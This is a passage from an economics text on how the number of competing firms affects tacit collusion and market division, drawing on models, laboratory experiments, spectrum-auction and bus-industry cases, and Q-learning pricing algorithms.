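Incumbency can serve the same purpose. Byford and Gans suggest that two retail chains might start in different parts of a country, expand until they meet, and recognise what a fight would cost them. They offer this as a conjecture, because their model doesn't explain how a division starts. *Collusive Networks in Market Sharing Agreements* (Roldán, 2008) describes four savings banks in the Basque Country and Navarre that opened no branches in each other's "traditional" territories between 1990 and 2005, while expanding into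 other provinces. The Spanish competition authority found that the banks had agreed to stay out of each other's territories, so the case isn't evidence of tacit division, but it does show that more than two firms can divide a market along historical boundaries.

### Dividing a market pair by pair

When several firms compete, two of them might stay out of each other's territories while a third goes on competing everywhere. In *Market sharing agreements and collusive networks*, Belleflamme and Bloch (2004) analysed which patterns of such pairwise agreements are stable. In their model, each firm has a home market and can sell in all the others, and an agreement keeps two firms out of each other's home markets. A pattern is stable if no firm wants to drop an agreement and no two firms want to add one.

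When firms and markets are symmetric, the stable patterns of agreements consist of groups in which every member has an agreement with every other member. The groups differ in size, and each must exceed a minimum size. Firms typically form fewer agreements than would be best for the industry, but more than would be best for society.

The minimum size arises because a firm that signs an agreement gives up its profit in the other firm's market in exchange for one fewer competitor at home. If π(n) is a firm's profit in a market with n sellers, two firms whose home markets each have n sellers gain from an agreement only if π(n − 1) is at least twice π(n).

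In the example with all costs at 50, a pair of firms gains by withdrawing from each other's home markets if there are only two firms, but loses if there are three. With two firms, each gives up 556 abroad and gains 694 at home. With three, each firm in the pair gives up 312.5 abroad and gains only 243 at home, because the third firm is still selling there. All three would earn more under a complete division, 1,250 instead of 937.5, but the first pair to withdraw would lose money. Two firms can therefore divide the markets in a single reciprocal step, while three must take several steps together, which is hard to do without talking.

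With three firms, a home advantage makes the first step profitable, but the process can still stall. The first two firms to withdraw each give up 200 and gain 289. If the third firm then signs with only one of them, it gives up 356, because that market has become more profitable, and gains 289. It therefore does better to stay out and benefit from the other two firms' restraint. The third firm would gain from signing with both at once, because it would give up 711 and gain 1,000.

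Other forms of demand allow several firms to divide a market partially. Roldán gives an example with five firms in which each additional seller in a market cuts every firm's profit there by the same proportion. Any two firms in equally crowded markets then gain from an agreement. The five can form a single group, a group of four with one outsider, or a group of three and a group of two. If a firm may also cancel all its agreements at once, only the split into three and two survives. Each home market in the larger group then has three sellers, and each in the smaller group has four, so the agreements reduce competition without giving any firm a monopoly.

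In these models, agreements are enforceable, much like Selten's quotas. The models show which divisions firms would want to join, but not whether fear of retaliation would hold those divisions together. The thresholds in the table apply to a division that already exists, so they don't show whether firms would want to join it. A tacit division needs both firms that want to join and enough fear of retaliation to keep them in it. When firms are identical, adding a third makes the first requirement much harder to meet but barely changes the second.

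## What experiments with people show as competitors are added

In the models, a third or fourth firm often raises the critical discount factor only modestly, and patient firms can collude even in large groups. To find out how people behave, economists pay students to run imaginary firms. Each participant chooses a price or quantity every round, sees the market outcome, and is paid in proportion to the profit earned. The researcher sets the costs and the demand curve and so knows the Nash and monopoly levels exactly, which nobody does for a real market. Nearly all of these experiments put the firms in one shared market, so they are more relevant to high prices than to market division, which has a smaller experimental literature.

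Most of the experiments also run for a fixed number of rounds. If the participants know which round is the last, in theory they should not collude. Everyone will cheat in the last round because they have nothing to lose by then, which leaves nothing to lose in the round before it, and so on back to the start. People collude anyway, so the critical discount factor can suggest where collusion will be easier, even though it doesn't strictly apply to these games.

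### From two firms to five

The best-known test is by Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*. They ran eight markets with three firms and six each with two, four and five. The firms chose quantities for 25 rounds, always against the same rivals, and could not communicate. Average output was 0.89 of the Nash level with two firms, 0.99 with three, 0.98 with four and 1.05 with five. Perfect collusion would have meant 0.75 with two firms and 0.60 with five. Two of the six duopolies were collusive, meaning their output was closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level, but none of the 20 larger markets was.

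Collusion fell most between two and three firms, with a smaller drop between four and five. However, the duopoly average depends heavily on two pairs of students, and eight three-firm markets and six four-firm markets are too few to show whether collusion differed between those two sizes.

Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, pooled ten earlier experiments that varied the number of firms. The collusion index was 0.35 higher with two firms than with three. It was 0.02 higher with four firms than with three, well within the margin of error. This second comparison was weak because only three of the ten experiments included both three-firm and four-firm markets.

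Horstmann then ran his own experiment, in which 212 students played 60 rounds in markets of two, three or four firms. The products were partly interchangeable, and the firms set prices in half of the treatments and quantities in the other half. In a second experiment, 84 students set prices in markets where one firm had a better product, which raised its Nash profit 50 per cent above its rivals'. The table gives the average collusion index for each market size. Horstmann calculated the figures shown for Huck and colleagues.

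| Experiment | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huck and colleagues, quantities | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.27 |
| Horstmann, quantities | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 | – |
| Horstmann, prices | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.39 | – |
| Horstmann, prices, one stronger firm | – | 0.32 | 0.21 | – |

With equal firms, and with prices and quantities taken together, Horstmann estimated that his profit-based index of collusion fell by 0.26 from two firms to three and by 0.08 from three to four. Each estimate had a standard error of about 0.12, so only the first drop was clearly different from zero. When he measured collusion by prices and quantities instead of profits, the drops were 0.20 and 0.14, and again only the first was statistically significant. He concluded that three firms compete about as hard as four.

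*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018), the version of the study published two years later, reached a different conclusion. It had 368 participants, compared with 296 in the thesis, and reports that collusion falls strictly from two firms to three and from three to four, whether firms set prices or quantities and whether or not the firms are equal. The two conclusions are compatible if the drop from three to four is real but small enough to need a large sample to detect. The thesis figures are consistent with that, since the index is lower with four firms than with three in each of Horstmann's own experiments. However, the drop from three to four is still less well established than the drop from two to three.

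The result again depends on the baseline. If collusion is measured from the fully competitive outcome, as Engel did, both steps in the thesis are significant, at 0.10 each. But on that scale the Nash level itself falls as firms are added. Under price competition in this experiment, it was 0.75 with two firms, 0.56 with three and 0.44 with four. Participants who never colluded and did the best they could each round would therefore have produced a steady decline in measured collusion.

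Making the firms unequal reduced collusion about as much as adding a firm. When one of three firms had a better product, the index fell from 0.61 to 0.32, compared with 0.39 for four equal firms. This agrees with the earlier calculation that unequal shares can hinder collusion more than an additional competitor does, although here the stronger firm and its rivals colluded about equally. Participants' concern for other people's earnings, as measured by questionnaires, did not explain the result.

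### More rounds and faster reactions

Four firms might learn to collude if they had more time. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015) reports an experiment with 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, using the same market that illustrated the gain from cheating earlier. The experiment had six duopolies and six four-firm markets, and participants kept the same rivals throughout.

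The participants did not know how profits depended on output, but after each round they could see what every firm had produced and earned. This kind of information tends to make people compete hard. All firms receive the same price, so as long as it exceeds the unit cost, the firm that produces most also earns most. Anyone who copies that firm raises total output and lowers everyone's profit. In the first 25 rounds, output was far above the Nash level in markets with two firms as well as in those with four.

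After about 400 rounds, the median output of the duopolies had fallen below the Nash level. Three pairs sustained the monopoly output, while the other three settled near the Nash level. Over the last 400 rounds, a duopolist earned 1,135 per round on average, compared with 1,089 at the Nash level and 1,225 at the monopoly level.

Output in the four-firm markets also drifted down, but the decline stopped after about 600 rounds, with the median still above the Nash level. Output in one market fell close to the monopoly level around round 800 and then rose again. In three of the six markets, it never fell to the Nash level. Each firm earned an average of 222 over the last 400 rounds, compared with a Nash profit of 392 and a monopoly profit of 613. The collusion index is about 0.33 for the duopolies and −0.77 for the four-firm markets.

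The critical discount factor for this market is 0.53 with two firms and 0.61 with four, a gap that seems far too small to explain such a difference in behaviour. A more important factor may be that a firm which cuts its output loses money until the others follow, and with four firms, three others have to follow rather than one.

The evidence on three firms over so long a period is less clear. Oechssler and colleagues were checking an earlier 1,200-round experiment by Friedman, Huck and colleagues, which found that markets with two firms and markets with three both became collusive. The earlier experiment used a different demand curve, in which the monopoly output was the lowest a firm could choose, so the results are not directly comparable. Together, they still suggest that three firms, given enough time, may behave more like two than like four.

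Duopolies also colluded more than three-firm markets when participants could react faster. In another experiment in his thesis, Horstmann let participants change their price or quantity at any moment, with profits updated every fifth of a second. He found less collusion than in ordinary rounds, although he had expected more because a cheater's advantage lasts only until rivals notice. The index was 0.74 with two firms and 0.51 with three when they set prices, and 0.76 and 0.23 when they set quantities.

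### Rivals who never form a history

Collusion can fall when there are more than two sellers even if they cannot punish each other, so fear of punishment does not seem to explain the whole number effect. In *Price competition and market concentration*, Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) had participants sell identical goods for ten rounds, with the cheapest seller taking the whole market. They shuffled the participants into new groups after every round, so a seller who had been undercut could not retaliate against the rival responsible. Horstmann puts the collusion index in this experiment at 0.26 with two sellers, 0.07 with three and 0.08 with four.

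A likely reason is that charging a high price is riskier against several rivals than against one. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022) point out in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* that sales in such a market depend on the lowest price, and that somebody is more likely to name a low price in a larger group. Suppose that production costs nothing, that buyers will pay up to 100, and that each rival's price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A seller then earns the most on average by charging 50 against one rival, about 33 against two, and 25 against three. In this example, prices fall as sellers are added even though each seller considers only the current round.

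Repeated play against the same rivals still matters. *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies* (Orzen, 2008) compared participants who kept the same rivals with participants who got new ones every round. Some buyers in the experiment did not compare prices. A seller with many rivals is unlikely to be the cheapest and may do better by charging those buyers a high price, so the theory for a single round predicts that prices rise with the number of sellers. By Horstmann's figures, the index for two sellers was 0.35 with the same rivals and 0.11 with changing ones. For four sellers, it was about zero in both cases.

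Keeping the same rivals tripled collusion between two sellers but had no effect among four. The difference between two sellers and four was about a third as large with changing rivals as with fixed ones. One experiment can't establish whether that proportion holds elsewhere. If it does, most of the effect of the number of sellers depends on repeated contact, but about a third of it has nothing to do with punishment.

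### Separating the number from the incentives

Adding a firm to an ordinary quantity market also changes how much each firm gains by cheating and where the collusive output lies among the options on the participant's screen. The change in position alone can make the number of firms appear to affect collusion when it does not.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas ran an ordinary market in which each firm could produce from 0 to 50 units. The Nash output was 26.7 units per firm with two firms and 16 with four. Participants who chose completely at random would produce 25 units on average in both cases. With two firms, this is 0.94 times the Nash output and looks mildly collusive. With four, it is 1.56 times the Nash output and looks fiercely competitive. Real participants don't choose at random, but they do make mistakes, and with four firms there is much more room for mistakes above the Nash output than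 below it.

To remove these differences, the two economists changed how rivals' output affects a firm's price. In an ordinary market, every unit a rival sells counts equally, so three rivals push the price down three times as far as one. In their redesigned market, the price depends on three times the rivals' average output. One rival producing 16 units then does as much damage as three rivals producing 16 each. In formal terms, each firm's price is

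81 − (own output) − θ × (total output of the others), with θ = 3/(n − 1).

The collusive output is 10 units per firm and the Nash output is 16, whether the group has two, three or four firms. Each firm earns 530 if all collude and 386 if all produce the Nash output, and the gain from cheating is also the same for every group size. The critical discount factor is 0.61 in all three cases, whereas in the ordinary market it is lower for two firms than for four.

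The experimenters relabelled the outputs to deal with salience, the tendency to pick options that stand out. Participants chose a number from 0 to 16 that stood for an output between 8 and 24 units. Higher numbers meant more output for half of the participants and less output for the other half.

In total, 360 people played 20 rounds with fixed rivals. The ordinary markets reproduced the familiar pattern, with output rising from 1.02 of the Nash level for two firms to 1.30 for four. In the redesigned markets, output was 0.98 of the Nash level for two firms, 0.99 for three and 1.00 for four, and average profits were 387, 371 and 372. None of these differences was statistically significant. Reversing the labels changed output by about 9 per cent of the Nash level, several times as much as going from two firms to four. This was partly because people liked to pick the number 10, which meant a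 fairly low output under one labelling and a fairly high one under the other.

This is good evidence that the number of firms does not by itself determine how hard they compete on average. It also casts doubt on some of the older results. In the ordinary markets, the two-firm groups produced slightly more than the Nash output, so they were not colluding. The number effect arose because groups of four exceeded the Nash output by 30 per cent.

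Adding a firm to a real market may still be useful, because outside the laboratory nobody adjusts θ when a competitor arrives, so the incentives change along with the number of firms. The redesigned duopoly is also unusual, since a rival's unit lowers a firm's price three times as much as the firm's own unit does. For merger control, Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude only that regulators should look at how a merger changes incentives and not rely on a count of firms.

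It is also hard to infer much about collusion from these markets because so little of it took place. Average output was close to the Nash level in every redesigned group, and if two firms hardly collude, adding a third and fourth cannot reduce collusion much.

In the redesigned markets, a participant in a group of two chose a collusive output (closer to 10 than to 16) in 5.8 of the 20 rounds, compared with 4.1 in a group of three and 3.0 in a group of four. The averages still match because smaller groups also strayed further in the competitive direction. Hanaki and Masiliūnas think this difference comes mainly from what participants observed, though they allow that some pairs may have colluded. A single rival's output varies more than the average of three rivals, so an extreme response is more often right. The spread may matter as much as the average to a regulator who worries about the occasional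 market that goes badly wrong.

### Doubt about what the others will do

A newer experiment, *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025), also held the incentives fixed and did find an effect of the number of players. It used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. In the basic version, a player earns 14 if everyone cooperates and 10 if everyone defects, while a lone defector earns 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Otherwise, payoffs depend on the share of the other players who cooperate. The four figures are therefore the same for any number of players, and the critical discount factor is always 0.5.

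Participants played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average. Players cooperated 57 per cent of the time in groups of two, and the rate fell with every increase in group size, to 13 per cent in groups of nine.

Cooperation also rose with practice in groups of two and three. Between the first seven games and the last seven, it increased by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three. Groups of four or more did not learn to cooperate, and their members rarely all cooperated at once.

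Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about which strategy the others have adopted. The ordinary critical discount factor does not account for this doubt, because it applies only once everyone is cooperating. A player who is still deciding how to start might think that each of the others is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and expect anyone who sees a defection to defect from then on.

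Cooperating in the first round costs this player 4, since it brings 14 instead of 18 if the others all cooperate, and 6 instead of 10 if they all defect. The reward is an extra 4 in every later round, but only if all the others cooperated too. With n players, the probability of that is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. Starting to cooperate is therefore worthwhile only if

4 ≤ (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ × 4 × δ/(1 − δ).

The discount factor has to be at least 0.67 with two players, 0.80 with three, 0.89 with four and 0.97 with six, and above 0.99 with nine. Adding players doesn't change the temptation to break up an established arrangement, but it makes starting one much riskier. The discount factor in the experiment was about 0.998 per tenth of a second, which is above all of these thresholds, so the calculation predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

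One experiment with fixed incentives found an effect of the number of players and the other found none, possibly because small groups have an advantage mainly in games where at least some groups manage to cooperate. In another part of the 2025 study, participants cooperated much less when they could choose any degree of cooperation on a slider, instead of all or nothing. Each additional player then reduced cooperation by only about 1 percentage point, compared with nearly 5 in the all-or-nothing game. Participants in Hanaki and Masiliūnas's markets also had a graded choice, with 17 levels of output. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments differ in other ways too, including whether participants knew when the game would end.

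If this explanation is right, the number of competitors should matter more when the choice is simple. It should therefore matter more for market division than for pricing, because staying out of a rival's territory is closer to an all-or-nothing choice than setting a price is. None of these experiments tested this prediction.

### What talking changes

If larger groups fail because nobody knows what the others will do, letting them talk should help. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, tested this with 168 students in markets of two, four, six and eight firms. The firms had no production costs and sold identical goods to 300 buyers who would each pay up to 100. The firm with the lowest price served them all. In most of the markets, the firms played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 more in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting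 each price. Their promises were not binding.

According to Horstmann's calculations, when firms could not communicate, the collusion index was 0.50 with two firms, 0.06 with four, and lower with six and eight. Communication raised profits at every group size. Firms in smaller groups still did better than those in larger ones, but medium-sized groups gained the most from communicating. Two firms gained less because they already colluded fairly well without it, and the largest groups gained less because they found it hard to collude even with messages.

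Impatience cannot explain why four firms failed to collude when they could not talk. After the twentieth round, each further round took place with a probability of 5/6, which is equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.83. Four price-setting firms need only 0.75 to sustain collusion. Talking did not change that threshold or any firm's payoff, so the extra profit in groups that talked must have come from agreeing on a price and reassuring one another. Similarly, Martínez-Martínez and Normann report that Boczoń and colleagues (2024) overcame strategic uncertainty in a dilemma game by letting the players communicate. In markets where firms choose quantities, talk may even remove the effect of the number of firms, as it did in two experiments that Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite.

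Fonseca and Normann also ran four-firm markets in the opposite order, with messages first and silence afterwards. The firms went on colluding after the messages stopped. The evidence comes from just six markets, but it suggests that four firms can keep up an arrangement without talking, even though they could not create one that way. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to the risk if the competitors have been in contact before.

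These results may help explain the contrast Davies and Olczak found between the two-firm markets that worry the European Commission and prosecuted cartels, which averaged six members, often of considerably different sizes. If the gain from talking decides whether firms risk forming an illegal cartel, cartels should be most common in medium-sized groups. Two equal firms can often collude without talking, but six unequal firms are unlikely to manage it, so they may find a secret meeting worth the risk.

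Larger cartels have more people who might confess, so the average of six members among prosecuted cartels may overstate the size of cartels in general. The experiments don't have this problem, because the researcher sees every market, including those that never collude. But the participants were mostly students who played for an hour or two, and when firms didn't communicate, it was because the researcher prevented them from doing so.

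## Market division among people and firms

The most direct laboratory test of market division used only groups of three firms. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020) gave each group three identical markets, coloured yellow, red and blue, and assigned each firm one of these colours. The price in each market was 74 minus the total quantity on sale, and each unit cost 2 to produce, so the Nash price was 20 and the monopoly price 38. In the main experiment, 300 students in Hamburg played 20 rounds.

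For the first five rounds, each of the three firms could sell only in the market of its own colour, where it earned monopoly profits. After that, every firm could sell in all three markets. The early rounds had given the firms an obvious way to divide the markets, but they very rarely kept to their own. In rounds 6 to 10, prices were above the Nash level in all three markets about 40 per cent of the time, but mostly because the firms sold less in every market.

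Some groups could exchange typed messages once, for three minutes between rounds 10 and 11. Their average price over the last ten rounds was about 34, compared with 22 to 24 in groups that never talked. About half of the groups that talked agreed to return to their home markets, and just under a fifth agreed to restrict output everywhere. One student argued for home markets because that "is easier".

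Silent groups probably failed because all three firms have to withdraw together. The first two to leave each other's home markets would have lost money while the third kept selling in both, as in the earlier example with three identical firms. Firms can solve this problem with a short conversation, but evidently not with colours alone.

The critical discount factor predicted the students' behavior poorly. It is higher for dividing these markets than for sharing them, so Freitag and colleagues expected sharing to last longer. But groups that discussed both arrangements mostly chose division, and profits fell more slowly in groups that had agreed to divide. The difference in how fast profits fell was no longer statistically significant when the comparison excluded groups with only one market.

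Half of the treatments showed each firm what every firm had sold in each market, and the other half showed only the total. When firms could not exchange messages, knowing whom to punish did little to help them start dividing the markets. The average price was 23.7 when firms could identify an intruder and 21.8 when they could not, and this difference may be due to chance.

A further 117 participants, still in groups of three, had a fourth market that belonged to nobody, and their prices were about the same. Another 60, who could also talk but had only a single market, colluded less, and their restraint faded faster. Separate territories therefore seem to help people keep to an agreement.

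Other experiments tested whether firms that meet in many markets compete less hard with each other, which is called mutual forbearance. *Testing Forbearance Experimentally*, a two-firm study in the line of a 1992 experiment by Phillips and Mason, found that firms competed harder when they met in several unrelated markets. Mason and Phillips found that when entry brought rivals into contact across markets, output rose even in markets that nobody had entered, so contact can spread competition as well as restrain it. These experiments measured how hard firms competed, not whether each kept to its own markets.

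### Bidders who split the lots

People sometimes divide a market without talking when they can signal to each other through their moves. In *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, Kwasnica and Sherstyuk sold two lots, A and B, at the same time in rising-price auctions. The same bidders met in up to 25 auctions in a row, drew new private values each time, and could communicate only by bidding.

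Suppose lot A is worth 38 to Ann and 36 to Bob, while lot B is worth 8 to Ann and 29 to Bob. If they compete for both lots, Ann gets A for 36 and Bob gets B for 8. Now suppose each starts with the lot they value more and stops bidding once nobody competes with them. Both begin with A, and its price rises to 8. Bob would then have to bid 9 on A for a profit of at most 27, but he can bid 1 on B for a profit of 28, so he switches. Ann sees him switch and leaves B alone. If she bid on B as well, Bob could return to bidding on A. The seller gets 9 in total instead of 44.

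The experiment covered 120 markets, 99 with two bidders and 21 with five. There were 303 bidders, counting twice those who returned for a second session. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk called a market collusive if its average price was less than half of what competitive bidding would produce. By that standard, 21 of the 99 two-bidder markets and none of the 21 five-bidder markets were collusive.

Experienced bidders colluded much more often. When owning both lots brought no bonus, 3 of 30 markets with first-time pairs of bidders were collusive, compared with 7 of 12 where both bidders had already taken part in a two-bidder session. Colluding pairs usually took one lot each, but when owning both lots brought a bonus, they more often took turns buying both.

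Some bidders appear to have punished rivals at their own expense. In 79 cases, a bidder bid more than the lots were worth to them in at least two auctions, and only one of those bidders was in a collusive market. Most of these bids came after a rival had bid more than 5 on both lots, which would have broken a division of the lots. But ordinary competitive bidders also bid more than 5 on both lots, so the pattern only suggests punishment.

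The contrast between two bidders and five is weaker evidence for a number effect in market division than it appears, because there were two lots in both cases. With five bidders, three are left without a lot, and they have a strong reason to bid unless they trust that their turn will come. In the theory behind the experiment, bidders compete until only two are left, by which time the price has usually reached the competitive level. A cleaner test would give five bidders five lots. No one added bidders to a pair that had already learned to collude, so it remains unknown whether a newcomer would break up an existing division.

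### An offer in the opening bids

Telephone companies have split lots in the same way for much larger sums. On 28 October 1999, the German regulator auctioned ten blocks of mobile-phone spectrum to the country's four network operators. Nine blocks were identical and the tenth was 40 per cent larger. The minimum bid was 1 million marks for a standard block, and people expected the bidding to last for days. Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001), in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, reproduce the highest bids, shown here in millions of marks per block:

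| Round | Blocks 1–5 | Blocks 6–9 | Block 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mannesmann, 36.36 | Mannesmann, 40.00 | Mannesmann, 56.00 |
| 2 | T-Mobil, 40.01 | Mannesmann, 40.00 | Mannesmann, 56.00 |
| 3 | No new bids | No new bids | No new bids |

Mannesmann and T-Mobil ended with five blocks each, for 216 million and about 200 million marks.

The opening bids look like an offer because of the odd figure of 36.36. Bidders had to raise a standing bid by at least a set percentage, and T-Mobil's increase of just over 10 per cent was slightly more than the minimum. Adding 10 per cent to 36.36 gives almost exactly 40, the price Mannesmann had bid for blocks 6 to 9. The bid of 56 for the larger block also works out at 40 per unit of spectrum. The bids thus indicated five blocks for T-Mobil and a price at which both firms would pay the same rate.

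T-Mobil's acceptance could be binding because the auction's activity rule prevented a company that bid on fewer blocks from later bidding on more. Once T-Mobil bid on only five blocks, it could no longer bid on a sixth, so Mannesmann could stop bidding without fear that T-Mobil would later compete for its blocks.

Grimm and colleagues argue that none of this requires even tacit collusion. In their model, two equal bidders know each other's values, and each additional block is worth less than the one before. If Mannesmann bids for a sixth block, T-Mobil will bid to keep its fifth, which is worth more to it than a sixth is to Mannesmann. They end with five blocks each, as they began, but at higher prices. Both can foresee this, so each bids for half at the start. With small enough bidding steps, this is the only outcome that passes the usual tests of whether threats are credible.

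The three economists had advised one of the bidders, which is a reason for some caution. Other economists cited by Kwasnica and Sherstyuk say companies in the same auction divided the market through signals. Both groups agree on what the bids achieved but disagree about what would have happened without collusion. If the model is right, an even split at a low price was the auction's Nash equilibrium outcome, so the companies divided the blocks without colluding. The argument applies to two well-matched bidders and would need reworking for three or four.

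The auction had four bidders, however. The smaller two, E-Plus and Viag Interkom, already had more of this kind of spectrum than was on sale, and could meet their remaining needs by building more radio stations. The larger two could estimate the price at which the smaller two would drop out. The smaller bidders' presence probably explains why the price jumped to about 40 million marks instead of staying near 1 million, but it did not prevent the split.

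Regulators have punished cruder signals. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk recount that in 1997 the US Federal Communications Commission fined Mercury PCS $650,000 for revealing its bidding strategy through digits it added to the end of its bids.

### Bus companies and their territories

Companies that stay out of each other's areas may leave nothing to observe, unlike bidders in an auction, whose bids everyone can see. The UK Competition Commission's *Geographic market segregation and operator conduct* (2011) examines in unusual detail why large bus companies rarely competed directly.

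In August 2011, the Commission reported that conditions were right for tacit coordination but that it had found no clear case of it. By then it had received internal notes from the operator Go-Ahead about competition with its rival Arriva in north-east England between 2006 and 2009. After demanding more documents and questioning managers, the Commission changed its view in November.

In the documents, managers talked about their own "territory" or "patch", where they did not expect a large rival to challenge them. An operator that entered such an area could expect a quick response, possibly on its own most profitable routes. After Arriva competed with FirstGroup in Chester, for example, FirstGroup registered services against Arriva on the nearby Wirral, and Arriva retaliated. An operator could withdraw a service as a peace offer, but this did not always work. When FirstGroup withdrew some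 Wirral services, Arriva carried on in the Blacon corridor. Outside their core areas, operators often overlapped without retaliation.

Much of this was not tacit. Managers of Go-Ahead and Arriva were in frequent contact, told each other about their finances and planned moves, and suggested ways to reduce competition. The Commission's news release, published by Wired-Gov as *Limitations in Competition Between Bus Operators in the North-East* (2011), attributes the segregation to extensive communication as well as to signalling and retaliation. The case is good evidence that retaliation can protect territories, but much weaker evidence that companies can establish them without talking.

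The evidence of retaliation concerned three large operators, and the main confrontations each involved two of them: Arriva and Go-Ahead in the north-east, and Arriva and FirstGroup in Chester, the Wirral and Leicester.

Arriva and Stagecoach, another large operator, gave a simpler explanation for staying out, which was that the areas were already well served and entry would be unprofitable. Suppose a route brings in £100 a day and costs £70 to run, so a single operator makes £30 a day. A second operator that ran the same service and took half of the passengers would lose £20 a day. It would stay out even if the first operator promised never to retaliate, and a map of the two companies' routes would look the same as if they had colluded to divide the market.

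Arriva also complained that the theory could explain anything, because it treated a lack of competition as successful collusion and competition as failed collusion. That is a fair objection to an argument based only on route maps. Records of why managers added or withdrew particular services are better evidence, but they cover only a few areas.

The Competition Commission replied that it saw no marked differences in efficiency among the large operators and that barriers to entry weakened the threat of new competition. The final report, quoted in Pearson's *Fair fares?*, lists four features that limited competition: barriers to entry, high concentration, the way passengers choose a bus, and the avoidance of core territories. The first three also support the innocent explanation, because they could keep a rival out even if it was not choosing to hold back.

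### Telephone companies that stayed at home

The same ambiguity decided a major case in the United States. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, customers accused four regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete with one another and conspiring to keep newcomers out of their markets. The companies were descendants of the Bell monopoly, and each dominated its own region. According to the appeals court's decision, published by vLex, the customers argued that the companies' failure to enter one another's regions would be "anomalous" without an agreement.

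The plaintiffs also quoted Richard Notebaert, the chief executive of Qwest, as saying that competing in another company's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar" but that this did not make it right (*Bell v Twombly*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2007). If entry would have made money, the innocent explanation is somewhat weaker. But a quick dollar is not necessarily a lasting profit, and one executive's opinion does not establish an agreement among four companies.

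The U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two that parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy were not enough to let a lawsuit proceed, according to vLex's *U.S. Supreme Court Raises The Pleading Standard For Antitrust Conspiracies*. The court found that firms staying out of one another's regions did not by itself suggest an agreement.

The ruling did not establish why the companies stayed in their own territories. Each may have expected to lose money elsewhere, or each may have held back because it expected its neighbours to do the same. The second explanation would be tacit market division, which would be equally lawful. The customers lost when the court found their complaint inadequate, before they could search the companies' files. The British inquiry had also found no clear case of coordination until it obtained internal documents.

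### Counting the firms in a divided market

These cases involve two winning bidders, three bus operators and four telephone companies, but they do not show how the number of firms affects the risk of market division. People study such cases because a division occurred or someone alleged one, and nobody has counted the similar markets in which firms competed.

Counts of known divided markets can mislead about how the number of firms affects division, because they don't show how many markets of each size exist. Suppose an economy has 80 two-firm markets, of which eight are known to be divided, and four four-firm markets, of which two are. Most of the divided markets have two firms, but division is more common among four-firm markets (50 per cent) than among two-firm markets (10 per cent). Freitag and colleagues give this selection problem as one reason to use a laboratory. Of the experiments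 on division described here, only Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's compared group sizes, and it tested no groups of three or four bidders.

The cases show that a third or fourth company does not always prevent division, and that the relevant number may be smaller than the number of companies in the industry. Two of the four German bidders soon dropped out. The bus companies faced each other mostly in pairs, where their areas met, so another large operator at the far end of the country would have had little effect on Arriva and Go-Ahead in the north-east.

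## Learning algorithms that set prices

People often stop colluding when a third or fourth seller joins, seemingly in large part because they are unsure what the others will do. A pricing program can test prices for hundreds of thousands of rounds, so it has far more chances to learn this by trial and error. Economists have therefore asked whether programs can collude in groups where people usually fail. They have studied almost only high prices in a shared market, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that, with few exceptions, this work covers only two sellers.

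### How Q-learning sets a price

Most of these programs use Q-learning, a method for learning from experience which action works best in each situation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two such programs sold partly interchangeable products that each cost 1 to make. Each program could charge any of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. The Nash price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93.

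Each program keeps a table with a column for every price it can charge and a row for every situation it can be in. A situation consists only of the prices the two sellers charged in the last round. Each seller has 15 possible prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry is an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and then charging the price with the highest estimate in every later round.

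In each round, the program finds the row for last round's prices, charges a price and observes its profit. The new prices determine which row comes next. The program then revises the one entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next row).

Here δ is the discount factor (0.95), and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one round shifts the estimate. In the main experiment, α was 0.15.

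Suppose the entry for keeping a high price is 6.50, the round's profit is 0.33 and the highest entry in the next row is 6.60. The bracket comes to 0.33 + 0.95 × 6.60 = 6.60, and the entry rises to 6.515. Undercutting the rival might earn 0.40 in that round. But if the rival tends to respond by cutting its own price, the highest entry in the next row might be only 6.30, and the bracket comes to 6.385. The table therefore comes to reflect the profit lost to retaliation, although nobody programmed in the fact that rivals retaliate.

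Each program begins by choosing prices at random and does so less and less often, because a program that always chose the highest entry would never find out what the other prices were worth. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price was still 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and about 2 per cent after a million. Calvano and colleagues treated learning as complete when neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. With settings in the middle of the range they tried, learning took 850,000 rounds on average.

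### From two programs to four

The collusion index averaged 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

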